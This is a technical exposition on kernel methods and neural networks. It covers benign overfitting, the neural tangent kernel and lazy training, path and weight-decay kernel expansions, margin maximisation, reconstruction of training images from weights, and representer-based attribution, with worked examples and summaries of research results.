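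The same formula shows how high dimension helps. A rotation-invariant kernel on a sphere learns only the eigenfunctions up to degree ℓ if n is far above d^ℓ and far below d^(ℓ+1). The interpolant then spreads the remaining noise thinly over the many eigenfunctions of higher degree. If n is close to a whole power of d, the interpolant learns a substantial fraction of each eigenfunction of that degree, including the noise. *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) confirms that interpolation is inconsistent when n grows like a whole power of d. At the powers in between, it is consistent if the target has some smoothness, but its convergence rate is not always the best possible.

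### Adding a spike to the kernel

Low dimension does not rule out benign overfitting if we can change the kernel. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, replace an ordinary kernel k with

k(x, x') + λ·s(x, x'),

where s is a kernel so narrow that it is 1 when x = x' and almost 0 between any two different inputs in the data. The new Gram matrix is close to K + λI, so the coefficients of the exact fit are those of ridge regression with the old kernel. At a new input, the spikes contribute almost nothing and the prediction is the ridge prediction. At training point i, the spike adds λα_i, which is exactly the error that ridge regression leaves there.

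In the two-point example with labels 2 and 0 and λ = 0.5, the ridge coefficients are 1.5 and −0.5 and the fitted values are 1.25 and 0.25. The spikes add 0.75 and −0.25, which brings the fitted values to 2 and 0. Halfway between the inputs, the prediction is still 0.84, whereas the exact fit with the original kernel predicts 1.12.

Haas and colleagues prove that with suitable spikes, which become lower and narrower as n grows, the interpolant is consistent in any fixed dimension and can converge at nearly the best possible rate. They conclude that overfitting is "neither intrinsically helpful nor harmful" if we can choose the kernel.

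They also show that large derivatives are necessary. For the Laplace kernel and others of limited smoothness, if a function's norm is at most a constant multiple of the interpolant's and its training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction, its excess error stays above a constant multiple of σ². A very small penalty λ does not prevent this. For the Laplace kernel on a d-dimensional sphere, the expected excess error does not vanish if λ is of order n^(−1/d) or smaller.

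*Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) builds on the spiky construction, using kernels based on quantum computation. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, proves that for bounded kernels the minimum-norm interpolant is always inconsistent in certain norms slightly stronger than the root-mean-square error, so good average predictions do not imply convergence in every useful sense. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) also studies fixed dimension, and argues that this is often more realistic than the very high dimensions assumed in most work on benign overfitting in neural networks.

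### When to use an explicit penalty

Whether a kernel machine needs an explicit penalty depends on the kernel, the label noise and the dimension of the inputs. By Mallinar and colleagues' formula, fitting noisy labels exactly with a Laplace kernel adds half the noise variance to the error in two dimensions, but only 1% of it in a hundred. A poorly chosen penalty weight λ could easily add more error than that 1%. The dimension that matters is that of the surface the inputs lie on, which for images can be far smaller than the number of pixels. With a Gaussian kernel, noisy labels and few dimensions, omitting the penalty can make the predictions very poor. It therefore makes sense to include λ = 0 among the values compared by cross-validation.

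## When a wide neural network behaves as a kernel machine

Neural networks can often fit all their training labels too, but the representer theorem does not describe them directly. The main exception is a very wide network whose weights hardly change during training. Its learned function is its initial function plus a kernel expansion.

### Why the theorem does not apply directly

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x and a list of weights θ. With one hidden layer of m units, for example,

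f(x; θ) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(b_j·x),

where θ contains all the numbers a_j and vectors b_j, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as max(0, z), known as ReLU. Deeper networks apply the inner step repeatedly.

The representer theorem requires a search over a vector space of functions. Networks of width m do not form a vector space, because the sum of two of them generally needs 2m hidden units. The theorem also requires a penalty that increases with the function's RKHS norm. The usual penalty for networks, the sum of the squared weights, generally does not increase with that norm.

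The model f(x; w) = w_1²x_1 + w_2²x_2, which is linear in x but not in w, shows the problem with an ordinary weight penalty. The sum of the squared weights, w_1² + w_2², is the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients that multiply x_1 and x_2. In the earlier example with x = (2, 1) and label 2, the coefficients (1, 0) have the smallest ℓ1 norm of any that fit the label. They are outside the span of the data, so the conclusion of the representer theorem fails.

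### Linearising the network

Close to the initial weights θ_0, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f_0(x) + ∇f(x)·(θ − θ_0).

Here f_0 is the initial function, and ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight, evaluated at θ_0. The right-hand side is linear in θ, although it can still be highly nonlinear in x. It is a linear predictor with the feature map x ↦ ∇f(x), added to the fixed function f_0. The kernel of this feature map,

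k(x, x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x'),

is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

As with any kernel, gradient descent on the linearised model changes the function only within the span of the data. With the squared loss, small steps and an invertible Gram matrix K, training converges to

f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f_0(X)),

where f_0(X) lists the initial outputs at the training inputs. This is the exact fit with f_0 as the reference function. The smallest value of ‖θ − θ_0‖² that produces a given f equals the squared RKHS norm of f − f_0, so the representer theorem does cover a penalty on the distance from the initial weights.

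We can linearise any differentiable model in this way, but the approximation may not stay accurate until training ends. In the original network, the gradients ∇f(x), and therefore the NTK, change as the weights move. Training is lazy when these changes are negligible.

### Why the kernel can stay constant in a wide network

Jacot and colleagues draw the initial weights from a standard normal distribution and divide the sum in each layer by the square root of the number of units feeding into it. For the one-hidden-layer network above, differentiating with respect to a_j and b_j gives

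k(x, x') = (1/m) Σ_j [σ(b_j·x)σ(b_j·x') + a_j² σ'(b_j·x)σ'(b_j·x') x·x'].

This is an average over m independent units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches the same kernel as m grows, for almost every random draw of the weights.

Training barely changes the kernel, which is an average over the network's m units. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is of order 1/√m, so each weight moves by about 1/√m. Together, the m units change the output by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1, which is enough to fit the labels, but each term in the average changes by only about 1/√m.

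Jacot and colleagues prove this for deep networks with a smooth σ, over any fixed training time, as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) give a version for finite ReLU networks trained to convergence. The required width is polynomial in several quantities, including the number of examples and the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue of K. They also multiply the output by a small constant to make f_0 negligible, which requires a larger width. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) show that the learning rate must stay below a threshold. When they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, the relative change in the NTK shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width.

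The theorems assume that the training set stays fixed as the width grows. In practice, the training set is usually much larger than the width, as Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*.

### The Gaussian-process kernel

The first term in the formula for k comes from the last-layer weights a_j and the second from the hidden-layer weights b_j. If we freeze the hidden layer and train only the a_j, the model is exactly linear in the trained weights, and its kernel is the first term alone. In a wide network, this kernel is also the covariance between the initial outputs f_0(x) and f_0(x'). Since f_0(x) is a sum of many independent terms, f_0 approaches a draw from a Gaussian process with this covariance.

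The Gaussian-process kernel and the NTK are different similarity measures. With ReLU units and inputs of length 1, both depend only on the angle between the inputs. At 60 degrees, the Gaussian-process kernel is at 61% of its maximum and the NTK is at 47% of its own. At 90 degrees, the figures are 32% and 16%.

They also differ in their Bayesian interpretation. Lee and colleagues show that training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network gives a random draw from the Gaussian-process posterior. When every layer is trained, the predictions are also normally distributed across random initialisations, with mean k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, where k is now the NTK, but in general this distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

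### How the output scale causes lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that lazy training comes from the scale of the model's output and not from its width as such. Subtract the initial output from a model, so that training starts at zero, and multiply the result by α. The weights now need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the same labels, so the relative change in the gradients is also about 1/α. For the squared loss, training stays close to that of the linearised model when

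(initial error) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

is small. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both kinds of derivative by α, so it divides this ratio by α.

To see the effect in the two-weight model, we start from w = (1, 1) and train the scaled predictor α(w_1² − 1)x_1 + α(w_2² − 1)x_2 to fit the label 2 at x = (2, 1), using very small gradient steps. The last column gives the ratio of the weight of x_1 in the NTK to that of x_2. This ratio is 1 before training.

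| α | Final w | Coefficients of x_1 and x_2 | Relative weight of x_1 in the NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (9.83, 3.13) | (0.96, 0.09) | 9.8 |
| 1 | (1.35, 1.16) | (0.82, 0.35) | 1.35 |
| 100 | (1.004, 1.002) | (0.80, 0.40) | 1.004 |

With α = 100, the result is almost exactly the kernel solution (0.8, 0.4). With α = 0.01, the kernel changes greatly during training, and the result is close to the ℓ1 solution (1, 0). The model has two weights in every row.

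Width causes lazy training only when the network's output is scaled suitably. If we divide the sum over the m hidden units by m instead of √m, and raise the learning rate to match, the weights of individual units keep changing during training however wide the network is. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on 100-dimensional data labelled by a network with three hidden units. As m grew, networks with the 1/√m scaling generalised poorly, while the test error with the 1/m scaling stayed fairly close to zero.

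Deep networks also have more than one infinite-width limit. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, vary the output scale to move between a lazy limit and one in which hidden representations adapt to the labels. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the choice of limit as depending jointly on the initialisation scale, learning rate and width.

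### Which kernel results carry over

In the lazy limit, much of the earlier theory applies to the change f − f_0. For a convex loss, the training problem is convex in the linearised weights. Gradient descent on the squared loss finds the unique exact fit with the smallest norm of f − f_0, and early stopping shrinks the directions with small eigenvalues most. Jacot and colleagues prove that the limiting NTK is positive definite on the unit sphere for networks with at least one hidden layer, bias terms and a non-polynomial σ. Such a network can therefore fit any labels on distinct inputs from the sphere.

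The architecture and initialisation determine the NTK independently of the training labels, so the theory does not establish whether the kernel suits the task. For a fully connected network, the kernel is rotation-invariant, so the sample-size barrier described earlier for polynomial targets in many dimensions applies. Networks that learn features can need far fewer examples on some tasks.

A fixed kernel also limits what a network can transfer from one task to another. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that training a lazy network on a first task changes only the function it starts from on the second. One commenter objected that combinations of many neurons might change even if no single neuron does. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) likewise defines features that evolve during lazy training. In both cases, the predictor still depends only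 on the starting function f_0, the fixed kernel and the training data.

### Accuracy of infinitely wide networks

Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network, and in 2019 they compared such kernels with trained networks on CIFAR-10. The networks had 1,024 channels per layer. To keep the comparison fair, they used no data augmentation, weight decay or batch normalisation. Half of the architectures used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer.

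| Layers | Network, no pooling | NTK, no pooling | Network, pooling | NTK, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The kernels did better than the networks at small depths, though the three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training set. The deeper networks outperformed their kernels by up to 11 points. Pooling helped both methods, so the kernel keeps some of the benefit of a good architecture.

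Later work raised the best kernel accuracy considerably. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10 by using data augmentation to enlarge the training set twentyfold, to a million images, which gives a Gram matrix with a trillion entries. A kernel can also outperform a network when there is very little data. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues report that a convolutional NTK beat the network ResNet-34 by 1 to 3 points with 10 to 640 training images.

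Linearising a finite network gave much worse results than training it normally. Chizat and colleagues widened VGG-11 and ResNet-18 and trained each both normally and in linearised form, with α = 10⁷. Linearising reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for ResNet-18. Part of this gap reflects slow optimisation rather than the kernel itself, since the linearised models reached training accuracies of only 61% and 55%. Their Gram matrices had some very small eigenvalues, and gradient descent makes little progress in the corresponding directions.

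Lee and colleagues reported close agreement between a wide ResNet and its linearisation on CIFAR-10. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) notes that they seem to have stopped training at just under 80% training accuracy, and that a gap in test accuracy between the two models was opening by then.

### How much the kernel changes in ordinary training

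*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) measured how the NTK of finite networks changes during training. It defined the distance between the kernels at two moments as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their Gram matrices, treated as vectors. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel changed rapidly for the first few epochs and then continued to change at a slower, steady rate, even with a constant learning rate.

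They then trained the full network for some number of epochs, linearised it at that point and continued training the linear model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs did as well as the full 200 epochs of ordinary training. Nonlinear training kept its early advantage even at very small learning rates, so large steps are not the only reason these networks depart from the NTK limit.

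Vyas and colleagues dispute that the kernel's improvement slows down after the first few epochs. In their experiments, the NTK was almost constant for the first half epoch. After that, its test error fell by the same percentage with each doubling of training time. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales but looks like a fast start and a slow finish on ordinary scales, so the two sets of measurements are compatible. In both, the kernel keeps changing well after the first few epochs.

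Comparing accuracies at one sample size can mislead, because the better method may change as the data grow. Vyas and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error falls with the number of examples n. The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The error fell roughly like n^(−β), with these exponents:

| Method | β | Data needed to halve the error |
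|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| NTK of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| NTK of the finite network at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network kept its advantage over the NTK when trained with a learning rate ten times smaller, or with 16 or 1,024 channels instead of 64. With a fixed training set, widening the network first improved its accuracy and then reduced it towards that of the infinite-width NTK. These networks used the NTK scaling, so the result does not show that extra width reduces accuracy under other scalings.

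### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) tracked the NTK in small networks fitted to data on the structure of the proton. The kernel's leading eigenvectors barely moved for thousands of epochs, while the loss was on an early plateau, but they moved later. By the end of training, the space spanned by the first 24 eigenvectors had drifted by 0.14 to 0.26 for five of the six initialisation scales, on a measure where 0.90 meant almost complete rotation. A single run can therefore begin in the lazy regime and leave it.

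*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) found the opposite order in related fits, where the NTK changed first and stabilized later. It took longer to stabilize in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units than in one with layers of 28 and 20. At practical sizes, then, a wider network does not always reach a stable kernel sooner.

The lazy approximation is more promising for fine-tuning, which continues training an already trained model on a new task, because the weights may need to move only a little. The initial weights θ_0 are the pretrained ones, so the NTK already reflects the pretraining data. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that this kernel stays stable for sufficiently wide networks, including transformer decoders, the architecture of most large language models.

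Fine-tuning is not always lazy, however. According to *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), earlier work found kernel behaviour in language models only under specific conditions on the prompts and the scale of training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an explicit bias towards linearity during fine-tuning and uses properties of the NTK to predict how well different fine-tuning choices perform.

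## Writing a trained finite network as a kernel expansion

When training is not lazy, the formula for very wide networks no longer gives the trained network's predictions. Such a network can still be written in several ways as a weighted sum over its training points. The kernels in these sums are learned from the training data, and the representer theorem does not imply any of these expansions.

### The path kernel

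Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* follows the NTK through the whole of training. Suppose gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps on the sum of the losses. The weights θ then move at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σ_i ℓ'(y_i, f_t(x_i)) ∇f_t(x_i),

where f_t is the network at time t. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f_t(x)·dθ/dt, so

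df_t(x)/dt = −Σ_i ℓ'(y_i, f_t(x_i)) k_t(x, x_i),

where k_t(x, x_i) = ∇f_t(x)·∇f_t(x_i) is the NTK at time t. Integrating from the start of training to time T gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σ_i ∫ ℓ'(y_i, f_t(x_i)) k_t(x, x_i) dt.

This holds for any differentiable model. To turn it into something like a kernel expansion, Domingos defines the path kernel p(x, x') as the integral of k_t(x, x') over training. It is a valid kernel, because adding up positive semidefinite matrices gives another one. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x, x_i) then gives

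f_T(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_i a_i(x) p(x, x_i).

Here a_i(x) is the average of −ℓ' for example i over training, weighted by k_t(x, x_i). The weights depend on x, so the coefficient does too, as Domingos notes in a remark after the theorem. Lauditi and colleagues point out that the result therefore does not have the form given by the representer theorem, where the coefficients depend only on the training data.

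The two-weight model from the discussion of lazy training shows the effect. We set its output scale to 0.01 and train it on one example, the input (2, 1) with label 2, until the error has fallen from 2 to 0.2. That example then has a coefficient of 1.55 for the prediction at (1, 0) and 1.97 for the prediction at (0, 1). The first weight grows faster than the second, so more of the kernel's total for (1, 0) comes late in training, when the error is small, which makes that coefficient smaller.

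Because the coefficients can vary with x, the formula places little restriction on the function it represents. Wherever p(x, x_1) is not zero, any function f can be written as a_1(x)p(x, x_1) by setting a_1(x) = f(x)/p(x, x_1). The informative part of the theorem is the integral before it is divided by the kernel value. It gives each example's effect on the output at each moment of training.

A penalty on the weights adds another term that varies with x. Domingos groups this term with f_0. For a linear model, the path kernel is the linear kernel multiplied by the training time, so the kernel part of the formula always lies in the span of the data. An earlier example showed that an ℓ1-penalised solution can lie outside this span, and the formula covers such a solution only because the penalty contributes its own linear function of x. Domingos concludes that the solution of every convex learning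 problem is a kernel machine, but being a kernel machine in this sense is a much weaker property than the one in the representer theorem.

Domingos also argues that the theorem casts doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations, because gradient descent only selects among predefined features, the gradients of a predefined function. But we evaluate those gradients at weights that depend on the labels. The path kernel is an average of NTKs that change during training. Feature learning here means this change, so the theorem is compatible with a great deal of feature learning.

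### An exact expansion for finite training steps

Real training takes steps of finite size. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) derive an expansion that accounts for this and has coefficients that do not depend on x.

A single step of size η moves the weights in a straight line, by −η Σ_i ℓ'_i ∇f_s(x_i), where f_s is the network before the step and ℓ'_i is the slope of the loss on example i. The change in the output at x is the average of ∇f(x) along that line, multiplied by the movement:

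f_{s+1}(x) − f_s(x) = −η Σ_i ℓ'_i · (average of ∇f(x) along the step)·∇f_s(x_i).

This is exact, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. However, a kernel must be symmetric, and this expression treats the two inputs differently. It averages the gradient at x over the step but fixes the gradient at x_i at the start. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by tagging every input as a training point or not and letting the feature map depend on the tag. The resulting kernel need not be continuous, because a test image identical to a training image counts as a different input.

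Adding up the steps gives a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. To merge them into a single kernel machine, Bell and colleagues need the slopes ℓ'_i to stay the same throughout training. They therefore count the final log-softmax operation as part of the network, so that the outputs are the logarithms of the class probabilities. The loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so its slope is always −1 for that output and 0 for the others. They also need the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they set the last layer's weights to zero.

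With these choices, every training example has the same coefficient, and the kernel contains all the information about which examples matter. In an SVM, by contrast, the coefficients identify the support vectors. This construction is hard to extend to the squared loss, whose slope changes as the predictions improve. Moving that slope into the kernel makes the kernel depend on one input's label but not the other's, so the kernel is no longer symmetric.

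Bell and colleagues checked the formula on a network with one hidden layer, trained on three overlapping clusters of points in 100 dimensions. They approximated the average gradient using 100 points along each step and reproduced the network's outputs to within machine precision. They then tested a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The kernel's predictions clearly differed from the network's when they used a single point per step, which corresponds to the earlier path-kernel approximation, but matched closely when they used 200.

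Computing the kernel expansion requires the saved weights from every training step, the gradient at every training example for each set of saved weights, and the gradient at the new input at every point along every step. For 1,000 steps and 1,000 examples, that is a million training gradients for each class output, plus 200,000 gradients for each new input. This takes far more compute than running the network itself, which needs one forward pass. We also cannot use the kernel to predict what the network will learn, because we have to train the network before we can compute the kernel.

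The kernel is also not unique. Bell and colleagues note that we could connect the weights before and after a step by a different path, for example changing one weight at a time. This would produce another kernel machine with identical outputs. The individual terms could differ, so an exact expansion does not determine how much of a prediction to attribute to each training example.

### Weight decay gives an ordinary expansion

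A penalty on the size of the weights leads to a stronger result with a much shorter proof. Suppose training minimises

Σ_i ℓ(y_i, f(x_i; θ)) + λ‖θ‖²,

where the penalty is known as weight decay. At a stationary point, where the gradient of this objective is zero,

θ = (1/(2λ)) Σ_i (−ℓ'_i) ∇f(x_i).

The weights are thus a weighted sum of the gradients at the training points. To get from the weights to the predictions, assume that the network is homogeneous of degree κ, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^κ. (This κ is unrelated to the one in the learning-curve formula.) A ReLU network without offsets is homogeneous, with κ equal to its number of layers. Differentiating f(x; cθ) = c^κ f(x; θ) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives θ·∇f(x) = κf(x). Taking the inner product of the equation for θ with ∇f(x) therefore gives

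f(x) = (1/(2λκ)) Σ_i (−ℓ'_i) k(x, x_i),

where k is the NTK at the final weights. Lauditi and colleagues penalise (λ/2)‖θ‖² instead, which changes the factor to 1/(λκ).

This is a kernel expansion in the usual sense. The coefficients depend only on the training data and the final predictions on them, and the initial function no longer appears. The formula holds for any width, and the stationary point need not be a minimum. For a linear model, κ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one for the coefficients of a regularised kernel method. For the squared loss, the coefficients solve (K + λκI)α = y, so the network's predictions equal those of kernel ridge regression with the final NTK and regularisation strength λκ.

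The smallest possible network with two layers is f(x) = abx, where a and b are single weights. We train it on one example, x = 1 with label y, by minimising ½(ab − y)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²) with λ = 0.2. Halving both terms does not affect the solution. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

(y − ab)b = 0.2a and (y − ab)a = 0.2b,

so a = b and a² = y − 0.2 at the minimum (up to the signs of both weights). The NTK is k(x, x') = (a² + b²)xx', and κ is 2.

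For y = 1, a² is 0.8, so k(x, 1) = 1.6x. The error is 0.2, the coefficient is 0.2/(0.2 × 2) = 0.5, and the predictor is f(x) = 0.8x. For y = 2, the kernel becomes k(x, 1) = 3.6x and the predictor becomes f(x) = 1.8x, but the coefficient is still 0.5.

Changing the label changed the kernel but not the coefficient. Kernel ridge regression with the first kernel, 1.6xx', would instead double the coefficient to 1 for the label 2, giving the predictor 1.6x rather than 1.8x. The trained network is not a linear function of its labels, so no single fixed kernel can reproduce both results at this regularisation strength.

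The weights a = b = 0 are also a stationary point for any label. The kernel and the predictor are then both zero, and the formula still holds. The formula therefore does not guarantee that training has found a good solution.

The two-weight model f(x) = w_1²x_1 + w_2²x_2, for which weight decay acts as an ℓ1 penalty, shows that a learned kernel can allow an expansion over the training data where a fixed kernel does not. With one training point, (2, 1), labeled 2, and λ = 0.2, the solution is f(x) = 0.975x_1, which is not in the span of the data for the linear kernel. The final NTK is 4(w_1²x_1x'_1 + w_2²x_2x'_2). Training sets w_2 to zero, which removes x_2 from the kernel, so k(x, (2, 1)) = 7.8x_1, and the solution is a multiple of this function.

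### Testing the expansion on images

Lauditi and colleagues tested the expansion on a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units, trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Kernel regression using the final NTK closely matched the network's predictions on test images when they trained the network with weight decay, but the two disagreed when they trained it without weight decay.

This fails because the equation for θ involves dividing by λ. If λ is zero and the network fits its labels exactly, every slope ℓ'_i is zero and the stationarity condition does not determine θ. Weight decay gradually removes the influence of the initial weights, which otherwise persists.

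We can reproduce this failure with the two-weight model. Training it from w = (0.5, 0.5) without a penalty gives f(x) = 0.78x_1 + 0.44x_2, while the exact fit with the final NTK is 0.88x_1 + 0.25x_2. Both give 2 at the training input, but at (0, 1) the network predicts 0.44 and the kernel 0.25. Using the initial function as the reference raises the kernel's prediction to 0.41, still below the network's. Lauditi and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which regression with the final NTK approximated trained networks well, and note that there is no complete theory of when this happens.

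They also derive equations for the final kernel of an infinitely wide network that learns features. Solving them predicts the kernel without training a network. On the task of telling airplanes from automobiles, predictors using these kernels matched the test loss of trained networks with 5,000 hidden units. These predictors also had a lower test loss than the lazy kernels, except in a small range of sample sizes where feature learning led to overfitting. The computation the solver needs grows with the cube of both the number of examples and the number of time steps, so doubling both multiplies it by 64.

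Under the lazy output scaling, training a very wide network indefinitely with weight decay shrinks its features and predictions to zero. Lauditi and colleagues instead use a scaling in which the updates from feature learning are as large as those from weight decay, which allows a nonzero solution.

### Classification without a penalty

For the logistic loss, an expansion of the same kind exists even without weight decay. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the earlier result about linear classifiers and the hard-margin SVM to homogeneous networks, assuming that the summed training loss at some point falls below ln 2 (about 0.69). A single misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so from then on the network classifies every training example correctly.

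The weights then grow without limit. Lyu and Li prove that any direction they approach, after suitable rescaling, satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

These are the same type of conditions that gave the three cases for an SVM's coefficients. There are multipliers a_i ≥ 0 with

θ = Σ_i a_i y_i ∇f(x_i),

and a_i is zero unless y_i f(x_i) is exactly 1. Taking the inner product with ∇f(x) again gives a kernel expansion, f(x) = (1/κ) Σ_i a_i y_i k(x, x_i), in which only the training points on the margin have nonzero coefficients. Lyu and Li show that the limiting direction is that of a hard-margin SVM whose kernel is the NTK at the limiting weights. The SVM problem therefore refers to its own solution, since we need the weights to compute the kernel.

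For ReLU networks, the theorem covers gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, but for finite steps it requires a smoother network. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) cites a later, stronger result in which the direction converges to a single limit.

For a linear classifier, any point that satisfies the KKT conditions has the largest margin. This is not guaranteed for a deep network, because its constraints are not convex. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that even for two-layer ReLU networks, training may converge to a point that is not a local optimum of the margin problem.

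Convergence is also very slow. After t steps, the norm of the weights has grown only as (log t)^(1/κ). In an experiment on MNIST, Lyu and Li measured the margin after dividing out the size of the weights. With a constant learning rate, it was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to 0.0012 and the loss below 10^(−800). Ordinary training stops long before that, so the weights it produces can satisfy the equation only approximately.

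### Recovering training images from the weights

The approximation can nevertheless be good enough to reveal training data. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, treat the equation for θ as a puzzle in which the weights are known and the training inputs are not. They start from random images x_i and random multipliers a_i, and adjust both to minimise

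‖θ − Σ_i a_i y_i ∇f(x_i)‖²,

with extra terms that discourage negative multipliers and impossible pixel values. They do not need to know the number of training images, only an upper limit on it.

The main networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, such a network has about 4.1 million weights, and the equation must hold for each weight. A training set of 500 images contains only about 1.5 million unknown pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns.

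Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognisable training images from a network trained to separate 500 pictures of animals and vehicles. They did the same for a network that separated odd digits from even ones. The networks had test accuracies of 77.6% and 88.0%, respectively. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. The researchers also obtained good reconstructions from a network that is not homogeneous because it has offsets in every hidden layer.

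The conditions favoured the attack. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes through the data and started the first layer from very small weights, which greatly improved the results. Reconstruction became harder with more training images. They identified the best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker could not do. They have not proved that the equation has a unique solution. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes, to networks trained with weight decay, and to training sets of 5,000 images.

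### Attributing predictions through the last layer

The same stationarity argument applies to the last layer alone. Write the network as f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer. If training penalises λ‖w‖² and reaches a stationary point in w, then

f(x) = Σ_i α_i φ(x_i)·φ(x), with α_i = −ℓ'_i/(2λ).

The lower layers can have any form, and the network need not be homogeneous. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses the individual terms of this sum to explain predictions. Training examples with large positive terms raise the score of a class, and those with large negative terms lower it. In one case, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The most negative terms for the antelope class came from pictures that contained antelopes but were labeled as another animal.

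Most trained networks are not at an exact stationary point, and many were trained without this penalty. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit the last layer, with the penalty added, to reproduce the original network's outputs. For a pretrained VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the original and refitted outputs was almost 1. The coefficients then measure how far the refitted outputs are from the original ones, divided by 2λ, rather than how far the network is from the true labels.

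To test whether the coefficients can be used to find mislabeled examples, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of automobile and horse images and trained a logistic regression classifier on them. Its test accuracy was only 55%. Correcting labels in order of coefficient size uncovered as many flipped labels as correcting them in order of influence functions, which estimate the effect of reweighting an example, and it gave higher test accuracy. Because the classifier was linear, this result is only weak evidence about deep networks.

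Later work found several weaknesses:

- *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, objects that the method ignores all layers but the last. Some attacks that corrupt the training data are visible only in a network's first layer.
- *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that the method decomposes a network's scores, and that it is unclear how to use it to explain the loss on a test example.
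- *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) used the scores to find which sources of training data affected a prediction. They did better than the paper's own method on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and worse on ImageNet, and they did not work on CIFAR-10. The results depended heavily on λ.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, list five axioms for attribution scores. One of them is that an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other. They prove that the only scores satisfying all five have the form α_i k(x_i, x) for some continuous kernel k. The axioms do not determine k, so the scores also depend on the choice of kernel, which could come from the last layer, the NTK or influence functions.

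Once we have chosen k, Tsai and colleagues suggest fitting a regularised kernel predictor to the network's outputs. The representer theorem applies to this problem, so the fitted predictor is a kernel expansion on the training points. This expansion describes the fitted predictor, not the network. If the network's function is not in the span of the kernel functions at the training points, the scores do not add up to the network's prediction.

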